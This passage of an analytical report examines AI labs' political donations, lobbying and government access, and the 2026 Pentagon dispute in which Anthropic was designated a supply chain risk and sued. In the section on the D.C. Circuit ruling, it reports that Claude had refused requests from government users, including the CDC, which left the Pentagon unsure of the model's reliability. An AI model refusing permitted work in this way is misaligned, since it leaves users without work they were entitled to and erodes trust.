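*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) includes that benefit and reaches a more hopeful result. Companies that build products on a lab's model bear some of the cost when it fails, so they will pay more for a safer one. Competition generally increases investment in safety in the paper's economic model, but that competition is among the lab's customers, not among labs. The incentive covers only failures that cost those customers money, so it gives a lab a reason to make its model reliable but much less reason to delay a model that might help a stranger build a weapon.

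Labs would lose less by holding back if they agreed to slow down together, since none of them would fall behind the others. But *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) warns that this may raise antitrust concerns, and it calls on governments to create specific ways for labs to coordinate. A well-connected industry might find it easier to get permission to do so.

The prediction about competition would be wrong if labs kept costly promises after their rivals had dropped them, or if labs under equal competitive pressure behaved differently depending on their politics. Competition is the better explanation if labs drop promises soon after a rival's release, and politics is the better explanation if they drop them after an election or a contract dispute.

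The two are hard to separate for use limits. A rival that accepts the government's terms takes business from the lab that refuses. It also gives officials a replacement for that lab, which makes it easier for them to retaliate. Competition therefore raises *q* as well as *C*, and a lab that then gives up its limit may be responding to either.

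## How do the labs' political strategies differ?

The labs differ most in who funds their politics and what laws those funders want. Anthropic uses company money to campaign for stricter rules. OpenAI says it gives nothing to super PACs as a company, but its president has given $25 million to one that supports President Trump and $25 million to another that wants light regulation. Google, Meta and Microsoft rely more on large lobbying operations, and Meta also funds super PACs active in state politics. At xAI, which now belongs to Musk's rocket company SpaceX, most of the political money is Musk's own.

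### Company money and personal money

The first large gifts went to Trump's second inauguration in January 2025. Meta and Google each gave $1 million, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally gave the same amount. Donors then turned to Congress. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to the industry's super PACs and nonprofits ahead of the 2026 midterms. That total probably includes about $75 million for the super PAC Leading the Future and about $40 million from Anthropic to an opposing nonprofit.

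Leading the Future launched in August 2025 and supports a single set of national AI rules that would override state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million.

Leading the Future has announced more money than its filings show. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported the group's April statement that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million. But Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) found only $75 million in the super PAC's filings through June. Affiliated groups may account for some of the gap, and promised money may account for more. Leading the Future had said that the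 Brockmans would give a second $25 million in early 2026, but the money never arrived.

The Brockmans also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., Trump's main super PAC, in the fall of 2025. MAGA Inc. raised $102 million in the second half of the year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Schwarzman, OpenAI’s Brockman Boost $102 Million Trump War Chest* (2026), so the Brockmans gave about a quarter of the total. Until then, Greg Brockman's largest federal donation had been $2,700 to Hillary Clinton in 2016, according to NOTUS's *A New Generation of MAGA Megadonors Is Emerging*.

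Whether any of this counts as OpenAI's political spending is debatable. OpenAI wrote in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that it had given nothing to super PACs or candidates, had no employee PAC, and did not direct Leading the Future. It did not mention gifts to nonprofits, which is where Anthropic's company money went. Andreessen and Horowitz's firm has invested in OpenAI, but also in xAI and many smaller AI companies, so their $50 million is poor evidence of what OpenAI wants. Brockman's gifts are better evidence because he helps run the company.

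Anthropic gave $20 million to the nonprofit Public First Action in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) stated that neither gift may be used to influence an election. This restriction is weaker than it looks, because money for public education frees the nonprofit to spend other donors' money on campaigns. Only part of the network's funding came from Anthropic, however. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that total at the end of June, when Anthropic had given only the first $20 million. The nonprofit does not disclose its donors, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the rest came from people at Anthropic.

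Three super PACs work with Public First Action, one for each party and one for both. They can spend on elections, and their donors are public. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million in May 2026, and five other employees together gave more than $2 million.

Meta puts company money directly into super PACs. According to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), it funds some that aim to shape AI policy in Texas and California, and it funds another with Google for California's legislative races. State races are attractive because states have passed AI laws while Congress has not.

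Musk gave more than $65 million to federal candidates and committees in 2025, which NOTUS found was more than any other individual had publicly given. This was well below the $288 million he spent on the 2024 election but more than the Brockmans' $50 million.

### Lobbying

Meta spent $26.29 million on lobbying in 2025, more than any other company in any industry, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent $13.10 million and Microsoft $9.36 million. These firms also lobby on privacy, competition and trade, so their totals overstate what they spend lobbying on AI rules.

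OpenAI and Anthropic spend much less on lobbying than Google, but their spending is growing fast. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $3.53 million, OpenAI $2.22 million and Google about $6.5 million, according to Financial Times figures in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Anthropic's spending had nearly tripled in a year, and OpenAI's had nearly doubled.

Anthropic's lobbying spending was growing before its dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026. Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* shows that it had risen in every quarter but one since the end of 2023. The dispute may have accelerated this growth, since firms tend to lobby more when they are in trouble, and spending rose from $1.1 million in the last quarter of 2025 to $1.6 million in the first quarter of 2026.

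Anthropic's lobbyists worked on export controls, cybersecurity and safety standards in the second quarter, and met White House officials and members of both chambers of Congress, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The company's bad relations with the administration evidently did not prevent it from getting White House meetings.

Spending rose again in the third quarter, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent $7.5 million, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. Meta alone spent $5.9 million that quarter, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

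### Access to the administration

Personal access is harder to measure than money because outsiders can see only the public contacts. Altman joined Trump at the White House the day after the inauguration to announce Stargate, a plan to build data centers for OpenAI. In September 2025, Altman, Brockman, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Satya Nadella of Microsoft attended a White House dinner for technology leaders. Musk and Amodei did not attend.

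Some executives have formal government roles. In June 2025, the US Army made Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Andrew Bosworth of Meta reserve officers to advise it on technology. In March 2026, Trump appointed Zuckerberg and Google co-founder Sergey Brin to his council of science and technology advisers.

The labs look more alike in whom they hire. OpenAI brought Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, onto its board in 2024. Meta made Dina Powell McCormick, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, its president in January 2026. A month later Anthropic gave a board seat to Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in the same administration. Anthropic therefore has Republican connections, but it has lacked the warm personal relationship with the president that Altman and Zuckerberg have cultivated. It still signed the White House accord in September 2026 along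 with its rivals.

### State laws and federal preemption

The main dispute over regulation is whether a federal law should override, or preempt, state laws on AI. In the summer of 2025, Republicans in Congress attached a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to a tax bill, but the Senate took it out. In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy. Bloomberg Government pointed out that the policy needs an act of Congress to outlast the administration, which helps explain why the industry then spent so much on congressional races.

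OpenAI and Google both asked the White House in March 2025 to preempt state AI laws. The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group that campaigns against large technology companies, says that Meta and Microsoft want preemption too. According to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), the industry argues that 50 sets of rules would slow development and give China an advantage. That is a reason to have one set of rules, but it doesn't settle how strict they should be, because a federal law weaker than the state laws it replaced would also create a single set.

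Leading the Future and Public First disagree less than their attacks on each other suggest. Both support some safeguards, including protections for children online, according to an article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, and their positions on preemption are not completely opposed.

Anthropic supported transparency laws in several states. By July 2026 it was also asking for independent evaluation of powerful models, civil penalties, and a government power to slow or block the release of a model that poses a serious risk of catastrophe. No other lab's stated position in these disputes goes as far. In October 2025, David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to get rules that suit it. The suspicion has some basis, since testing requirements are easier to meet for a company that already runs the tests, and the export controls Anthropic wants would hold back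 Chinese competitors. But pure self-interest is a less convincing explanation for the proposed power to block models, because it would apply to Anthropic's own.

OpenAI's position became more favorable to regulation in 2026. Its April policy proposals included audits, incident reporting and government restrictions on certain uses. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told Fortune (2026) that the proposals were a real improvement, but also pointed to Leading the Future's lobbying. People can therefore reach opposite conclusions about OpenAI depending on whether they judge it by its president's donations or its published proposals.

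xAI's record is inconsistent. Musk supported a strict California safety bill in 2024, which the governor vetoed. At the end of 2025, xAI sued California over a different law, which requires developers to disclose information about their training data.

The table shows each lab's strategy as of mid-November 2026, with the dates of particular gifts and events.

| Lab | Company money | Money from executives, investors and employees | Access | Position on regulation |
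|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $2.22 million on lobbying (first half of 2026); no gifts to super PACs or candidates, by its own account (June 2026) | Altman: $1 million to the inauguration (2025). Brockmans: $25 million to MAGA Inc. and $25 million to Leading the Future (2025). Andreessen and Horowitz: $50 million to Leading the Future (by June 2026) | Stargate announcement (January 2025); White House dinner (September 2025); executive in the Army Reserve (June 2025) | Asked for preemption (March 2025); proposed audits and incident reports (April 2026) |
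| Anthropic | $3.53 million on lobbying (first half of 2026); $40 million to Public First Action (February and July 2026), not for elections | Amodei: $1 million to Public First (May 2026). Five other employees: over $2 million (by June 2026) | Former Trump official on its board (February 2026); lobbyists' meetings at the White House (2026) | Supported state transparency laws; wants a federal power to block dangerous models (July 2026) |
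| Google | $13.10 million on lobbying (2025); $1 million to the inauguration (2025); shares a California super PAC with Meta (2026) | DeepMind employee: $250,000 to Public First (by June 2026) | White House dinner (September 2025); Brin on the science council (March 2026) | Asked for preemption (March 2025) |
| Meta | $26.29 million on lobbying (2025); $1 million to the inauguration (2025); super PACs in Texas and California (2026) | Small beside the company's own spending | White House dinner (September 2025); Zuckerberg on the science council (March 2026); former Trump official as president (January 2026) | Wants preemption, according to the Tech Oversight Project (2026) |
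| xAI (SpaceX) | SpaceX lobbies mainly on space and satellites | Musk: $288 million on the 2024 election and over $65 million in 2025 | Musk ran a White House cost-cutting effort until May 2025 | Musk backed a strict state bill (2024); xAI sued over a state disclosure law (2025) |
| Microsoft | $9.36 million on lobbying (2025) | No gifts comparable to Brockman's or Musk's | White House dinner (September 2025) | Wants preemption, according to the Tech Oversight Project (2026) |

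### Musk and Altman change course

Musk's record shows how quickly a strong connection can break. In June 2025, days after leaving the administration, he attacked Trump's tax bill, and Trump threatened to end government contracts with Musk's companies. Musk announced plans for a third party in July, but by November he was back at the White House for a dinner. His spending on the 2024 election did not protect him from the threat, although it may have made the reconciliation easier. A study that recorded xAI as connected throughout 2025 would miss the months when the connection was probably a liability.

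Altman, once a prominent Democratic donor, called himself "politically homeless" in July 2025 (Lutz, 2025, *Sam Altman slams Democratic Party, declares himself ‘politically homeless’*). By the following spring, OpenAI seemed to be courting Democrats again. The New Republic's *Sam Altman Is Giving OpenAI a Makeover to Woo Democrats* interpreted the company's April proposals as an appeal to a party that might win the midterms. The article is commentary rather than evidence of OpenAI's motives, but the timing is consistent with its interpretation.

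### Employees who gave against their employer's line

OpenAI's top-donating employees supported different politics from Brockman's. They gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Alex Bores, a New York candidate whom Leading the Future was trying to defeat, and to groups backing him (Pho and Waldron, 2026, *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*). In July 2026, some of the company's staff together pledged over $200,000 to a super PAC that opposes Leading the Future, the Guardrails Alliance. Anthropic's employees mostly gave the same way as their chief executive.

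The pressure seems to have worked. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, reports that on June 1, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, showed employees a preview of the blog post that distanced the company from outside political groups. Ten days after the post appeared, Brockman told staff that he had no plans to give more. In the message, quoted by Stan (2026) in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, he wrote that he felt terrible that the super PAC had become a distraction for people at the company.

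Brockman had other reasons to stop. He had said in May that he disagreed with some of the group's spending. The Guardrails Alliance also has an interest in claiming that pressure changed his mind, but Brockman himself mentioned the effect on staff in his message. The employees' $200,000 was less than 1% of the $25 million he held back, so their influence probably came from OpenAI's need to keep them rather than from their donations.

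Google's employees appear less in the filings, apart from the DeepMind employee who gave $250,000 to Public First. Brad Carson, a co-founder of Public First Action, has said that employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and X have also donated to the nonprofit, but its donor list is private.

### What the money achieved in the midterms

AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats. The most expensive was the June primary for a safe Democratic seat in Manhattan, in which Bores, a co-author of New York's law on frontier AI, was a candidate. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him. According to Fortune (2026), safety groups spent $19 million supporting him, including about $15 million from Public First. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives a lower combined total of $21.3 million for both sides because it covers only the two main networks.

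Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and promised afterward to take no cues from either company. The result was hardly a victory for light regulation, and it shows that outspending the other side by more than two to one was not enough. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported that a Utah lawmaker who had resisted White House pressure over an AI bill won his primary the same month.

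After the primaries, the networks became more cautious. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Backing sure winners can earn goodwill, but it also inflates a group's success rate. The crypto industry uses the same approach. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that the industry's main super PAC network won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

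Democrats won control of Congress in November (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*). The competitive race that Leading the Future spent the most on was South Carolina's Senate election, which Republican Darline Graham lost despite more than $4 million in support. Public First had mixed results. It spent $600,000 against a Colorado Republican who lost, but also $960,000 on the primary campaign of an Alabama Republican who then lost in November (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*).

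White counts $74.7 million spent on the losing side of competitive races, but crypto groups spent $64 million of that on a single Ohio Senate race, so the total is weak evidence about AI. The Republican losses don't prove that voters were punishing AI money either. Republicans did badly in general, so candidates backed by AI groups might have lost anyway. Local ballot measures on data centers are better evidence of a backlash, since voters rejected the projects in 40 of 41 cases.

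Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. It hasn't worked in close races, but a super PAC can also influence legislators who fear becoming its next target, and Leading the Future still has just over $20 million for the next election. The Brockmans' gift to MAGA Inc. may have earned goodwill with the president, who remains in office, but the committees that write AI laws will now have Democratic chairs.

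## Have better-connected labs won more government business?

In 2025, better-connected labs did not clearly win more government business. That summer the Pentagon gave four labs agreements of the same size, including one whose owner had just fallen out with President Trump. In 2026, Anthropic refused a contract term that its rivals accepted, and it lost its Pentagon work. The refusal explains that loss better than the company's politics do, but it doesn't explain why the government also tried to cut Anthropic off from every federal agency and every defense contractor.

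### Four equal agreements

In July 2025, the Pentagon announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. The equal ceilings suggest that officials did not simply reward political connections, which would have favored OpenAI and Google. Anthropic had no comparable access to the president, and xAI's founder, Musk, had broken with Trump the month before. Officials also had grounds to exclude xAI because its chatbot, Grok, had praised Hitler in public posts days before the announcement.

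The ceilings are only a rough measure of business won. When the Pentagon signed its agreement with OpenAI, it committed about $2 million, or 1% of the maximum, so labs with equal ceilings could be paid very different amounts. Agreements like these also take months to arrange, so officials may have largely settled xAI's while Musk was still working in the administration. If so, it is weak evidence of how the government treats someone who has fallen out of favor, although the Pentagon could still have dropped xAI in July and didn't.

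A buyer that wanted to try every leading model would have made the same four agreements. In the contracting studies, an official could usually find another firm to do the same job, but there are so few frontier labs that excluding one for political reasons means giving up one of the best models available.

Civilian agencies followed the same pattern. In August and September 2025, the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for the whole government, got agencies access to ChatGPT or Claude for $1, Google's Gemini for 47 cents and Grok for 42 cents. The labs were trying to win government users rather than earn money, so these deals are also little evidence about favoritism.

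### How the labs loosened their military limits

Most of the labs once restricted military work, and they began loosening those restrictions before Trump returned to office. In January 2024, OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy, though it kept a ban on developing weapons. In November 2024, Meta exempted American defense agencies and their contractors from its ban on military uses of its Llama models.

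Google made the most conspicuous change. In 2018, after employees protested its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon program for analyzing drone footage, Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It dropped the promise in February 2025, about two weeks after the inauguration. OpenAI and Meta had already made similar changes under President Biden, so competition for defense work is a simpler explanation for all three than the political motive that Google's timing suggests. xAI, founded in 2023, does not appear to have made a comparable promise.

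Anthropic loosened its limits too. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the company's history with the Pentagon. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version made for national security work. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision.

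These two limits were written terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing, and it could not see how the Pentagon used Claude. The limits had caused no trouble until then. While they were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

### The demand for "any lawful use"

In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's internal AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

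It gave a different reason for each. Amodei argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not protect Americans enough. On weapons, the company said Claude was not yet reliable enough for decisions in which a mistake could kill people. A better model might resolve the objection about weapons, but not the one about surveillance.

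On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The demand therefore applied to all suppliers, not only Anthropic, although Anthropic was already known to object to it. Amodei kept exchanging draft terms with Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the talks, while both sides argued their positions in the press. Amodei also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

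Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to an account that the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile because they imply that Claude is both a danger to the military and essential to it.

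Amodei refused publicly on February 26. Anthropic gave up its pause commitments the same month, but it did not give up these limits.

The next afternoon, Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The Pentagon itself could keep using Claude for up to six months.

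Hegseth formally made the designation on March 3, and Anthropic received the letter the next day. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here". On March 5, the department's chief information officer ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Anthropic estimated that the government's actions could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the maximum value of its Pentagon agreement. More than 100 business customers told the company they were worried about the designation, and one partner switched to a rival model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. These estimates come from Anthropic, which had an interest in making the damage look large. The government replied that the company's revenue had kept growing through the spring, but by then a court had suspended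 most of the measures.

### What OpenAI and the others accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. Its three stated red lines were mass surveillance of Americans, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The first two sound the same as Anthropic's. If the Pentagon had given OpenAI the same terms it had just punished Anthropic for requesting, that would be strong evidence of favoritism.

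The contract excerpts that OpenAI published allow the Pentagon to use its models for "all lawful purposes". They prohibit the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Pentagon policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not ban autonomous weapons. OpenAI's limit therefore allows whatever that policy allows, whereas Anthropic's would have applied even to lawful uses. OpenAI said later rule changes would not weaken its limits because the contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing.

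The surveillance limit was also weak at first. It ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but agencies can legally buy a lot of personal data from commercial brokers. After public criticism, Altman admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and on March 2 he announced stronger wording that prohibits intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data. Agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) would need a separate contract change to use the service.

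This brought OpenAI much closer to Anthropic's position on surveillance. But the word "intentionally" leaves out one of Anthropic's concerns, which was that an AI system might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended".

OpenAI may be better able to enforce its limits, however. It said its models would run only in the cloud, with safety systems it controls and security-cleared staff involved. Anthropic could not view or alter Claude once the Pentagon had installed it. If a lab can check compliance, a weaker promise might restrict the military more in practice than a stronger one without such checks.

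Other labs also accepted the Pentagon's wording. Days before Anthropic's deadline, xAI agreed to let the military use Grok on classified systems for all lawful purposes. This gave Hegseth an alternative to Claude and made his threat easier to carry out. In April, The Information reported that Google had signed a classified agreement for "any lawful government purpose". The agreement stated that the model should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gave Google no right to veto lawful military decisions.

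On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements for its classified networks with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and the startup Reflection AI, and soon added Oracle. The agreements covered "lawful operational use". Meta was not on the list, even though it spends more on lobbying than any other company. Lobbying alone evidently did not decide which companies were chosen. But most of these firms sell cloud services or chips as well as models, so the list is a poor measure of the labs' political influence.

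### Why Anthropic sued twice

Hegseth had relied on two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. It challenged the first, a 2010 law on defense purchases, in California. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, allows only the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) to review an exclusion. The courts reached opposite results within a month.

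| | California, August 27, 2026 | D.C. Circuit, September 25, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 2010 defense purchasing law | 2018 supply chain law |
| Who can pose a risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What counts as a risk | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, extracting data or other manipulation |
| Actions reviewed | The designation, Trump's order to all agencies, and Hegseth's ban on dealings with contractors | Exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain |
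| Main reason for the government's actions | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Result | Unlawful | Lawful, by 2 to 1 |

The difference in wording explains part of the conflict, because an American software supplier fits more easily under "any person" than under "an adversary". But it cannot explain why the courts disagreed about the government's motive, since they were judging the same events.

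### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin, a Biden appointee, suspended the government's measures in March. In August she ruled that they were retaliation for speech, in violation of the First Amendment.

Her evidence included the government's own language. Trump and Hegseth attacked Anthropic's ideology and rhetoric when they announced the measures. The formal designation rested on a four-page memo in which Michael argued that the risk was growing, partly because Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and had insisted on limits beyond those in the law.

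Lin also thought the government would not have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly, because the limits had been in place for two years and nobody at the Pentagon had mentioned a supply chain risk before the dispute became public. The government's lawyers had also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract allowed. Lin reasoned that if this were true, signing the contract would not have removed the supposed risk.

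Lin found little evidence for the risk described in Michael's memo, which had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation. Anthropic explained that it could not reach a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government offered no evidence to the contrary. The Pentagon also tested each new model before using it. Lin concluded that the 2010 law is aimed at covert sabotage, which is quite different from a supplier arguing openly about contract terms.

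She also found procedural failings. Anthropic had no chance to respond before the government acted, and Hegseth never explained why milder measures would not work. The government conceded that no law authorized his ban on all dealings between Anthropic and military contractors. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a summary by the law firm Wiley, the government's lawyers had already described a much narrower designation, under which contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon and, in some cases, to write software for the Pentagon.

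Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers. Supporters of the designation think this understates the problem. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which backed the Pentagon in court, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that the military faces real uncertainty when an important supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product. That uncertainty is a good reason to buy from someone else, but it hardly justifies stopping civilian agencies from using Claude.

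### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The appeals court had been skeptical of Anthropic from the start. In April it refused to suspend the exclusion while the case continued. According to a case summary by the Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing how the military obtains AI during an active conflict.

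In September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Both are Trump appointees, as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) noted after the May hearing.

The majority agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech and that the exclusion harmed the company, but saw no causal link between the advocacy and the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints their argument, which relies on the order of events. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it an agreement in July 2025 and sought a closer relationship. In January 2026, Amodei published a long essay calling for limits on AI weapons, and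 the Pentagon kept negotiating. It acted only after Anthropic refused the contract term.

The majority read Hegseth's insults the same way. He mocked the company's "virtue-signaling", but his post demanded full access to its models for every lawful purpose.

The judges also thought the Pentagon had good reason to worry about Claude. Anthropic trains its models to refuse certain tasks, and Claude had refused requests from government users more than once. There had also been a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the use of Claude in a military operation overseas. These events left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would work when needed.

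The California ruling makes these incidents look less serious. When Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had questioned how the military was using Claude in the overseas operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection. A commander might still reasonably worry about the next operation, and the D.C. Circuit deferred more to the Pentagon on such predictions than Lin did.

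The majority's reading of the 2018 law could affect other labs. Anthropic argued that the law was meant for hostile governments and other bad actors. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, explains that the judges rejected this argument. They took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging or controlling something, even without a bad motive, so they looked at "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*" it does it.

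Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, also a Republican appointee, dissented. She thought Congress had written the law to stop "nefarious actors" who subvert government systems by deception. In her view, the majority's definition covers any contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction the Pentagon considers unreasonable. Suppose a satellite company sells images to the military on condition that nobody uses them to track Americans, and cuts off access if someone does. The company has hidden nothing, but under the majority's definition the Pentagon could treat that condition as a supply chain risk.

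Henderson found that the law did not authorize the exclusion, so she did not decide whether the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. Her dissent therefore neither supports nor undermines Lin's view of the government's motive.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In its petition, the company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argues that an American company now gets less procedural protection than alleged foreign terrorist organizations, which are entitled to a chance to respond.

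The court had not decided on the petition by November 20. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. Unless the full court intervenes, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its supply chain, but the California ruling protects the company's right to compete for work at other agencies.

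### Politics or contract terms?

Both courts inferred the motive for the punishment from its timing, but the timing cannot establish the motive. In his statement of February 26, Amodei both refused the contract and publicly criticized the Pentagon, so the punishment that followed could have been a response to either.

Hegseth's ultimatum two days earlier is better evidence of motive. He threatened to designate Anthropic if it refused the term, which implies that he would have left it alone if it had signed. Michael was still trying to reach a deal after the designation. Officials who mainly wanted to punish a political opponent would have had little reason to offer it a way out. The government later argued that signing would not have removed the risk. This is evidence against that reading, but it is weaker than the secretary's offer at the time because it is a lawyer's argument made months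 afterward.

The pattern across the labs also supports the explanation based on contract terms. Google, xAI and OpenAI accepted lawful-use terms and got classified work. Anthropic got a contract with the same $200 million ceiling as the others in 2025 and lost its position only after refusing those terms. If poor connections had been enough to exclude a lab, the Pentagon probably would not have signed with Anthropic.

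Contract terms explain the scale of the punishment much less well. A buyer that dislikes a supplier's terms can end the contract, and Amodei had offered to help with the transition. Trump instead banned Anthropic from agencies that have nothing to do with weapons or surveillance, and Hegseth tried to ban it from dealing with thousands of private companies. Neither step was necessary to get the military a model without restrictions. Given this and the attacks on the company's ideology, political hostility is probably part of the explanation.

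In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei wrote that the Pentagon disfavored Anthropic because the company had not supported Trump, had supported AI regulation and had held to its red lines. He also dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". Amodei was not a neutral observer, and we can't tell from the memo how much each of the three reasons mattered. OpenAI had more useful political connections in Washington, but no public evidence connects Brockman's donation to Trump's super PAC with the Pentagon's decision.

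No well-connected lab refused the same term as Anthropic, so comparing Anthropic with OpenAI cannot separate the effect of connections from the effect of what each lab would sign. If Google or OpenAI had insisted on Anthropic's exact limits and lost only its contract, the harsher treatment of Anthropic would look political. If that lab had faced the same bans as Anthropic, the refusal would be enough to explain them.

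For the same reason, OpenAI's agreement is not yet good evidence that connections help a lab keep a use limit. OpenAI kept its red lines in name, but its weapons limit was weaker than the one Anthropic defended. Its surveillance limit is closer to Anthropic's, and the Pentagon strengthened it only days after punishing Anthropic, which is the best evidence of unequal treatment in the contracts themselves. But the Pentagon could accept the surveillance limit without giving up its general rule, because OpenAI had agreed to "all lawful purposes" and framed the limit as consistent with existing law.

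The government filed its record of the dispute on the public court docket, including emails in which Amodei and Michael exchanged draft language. A closer comparison would also require OpenAI's full contract, but the company has published only excerpts. The rest could show that OpenAI gave the Pentagon a final say that Anthropic would not. It could also show that the two companies' terms were nearly the same, which would make politics the better explanation.

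The government's need for a product also seems to have limited the effect of politics. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model for finding and fixing security flaws. Within weeks, Amodei was discussing it with senior White House officials, and news reports cited in the California ruling said NASA and the NSA had begun using it. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which was then defending its decision to exclude Anthropic as a security risk.

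## Have better-connected labs faced less enforcement?

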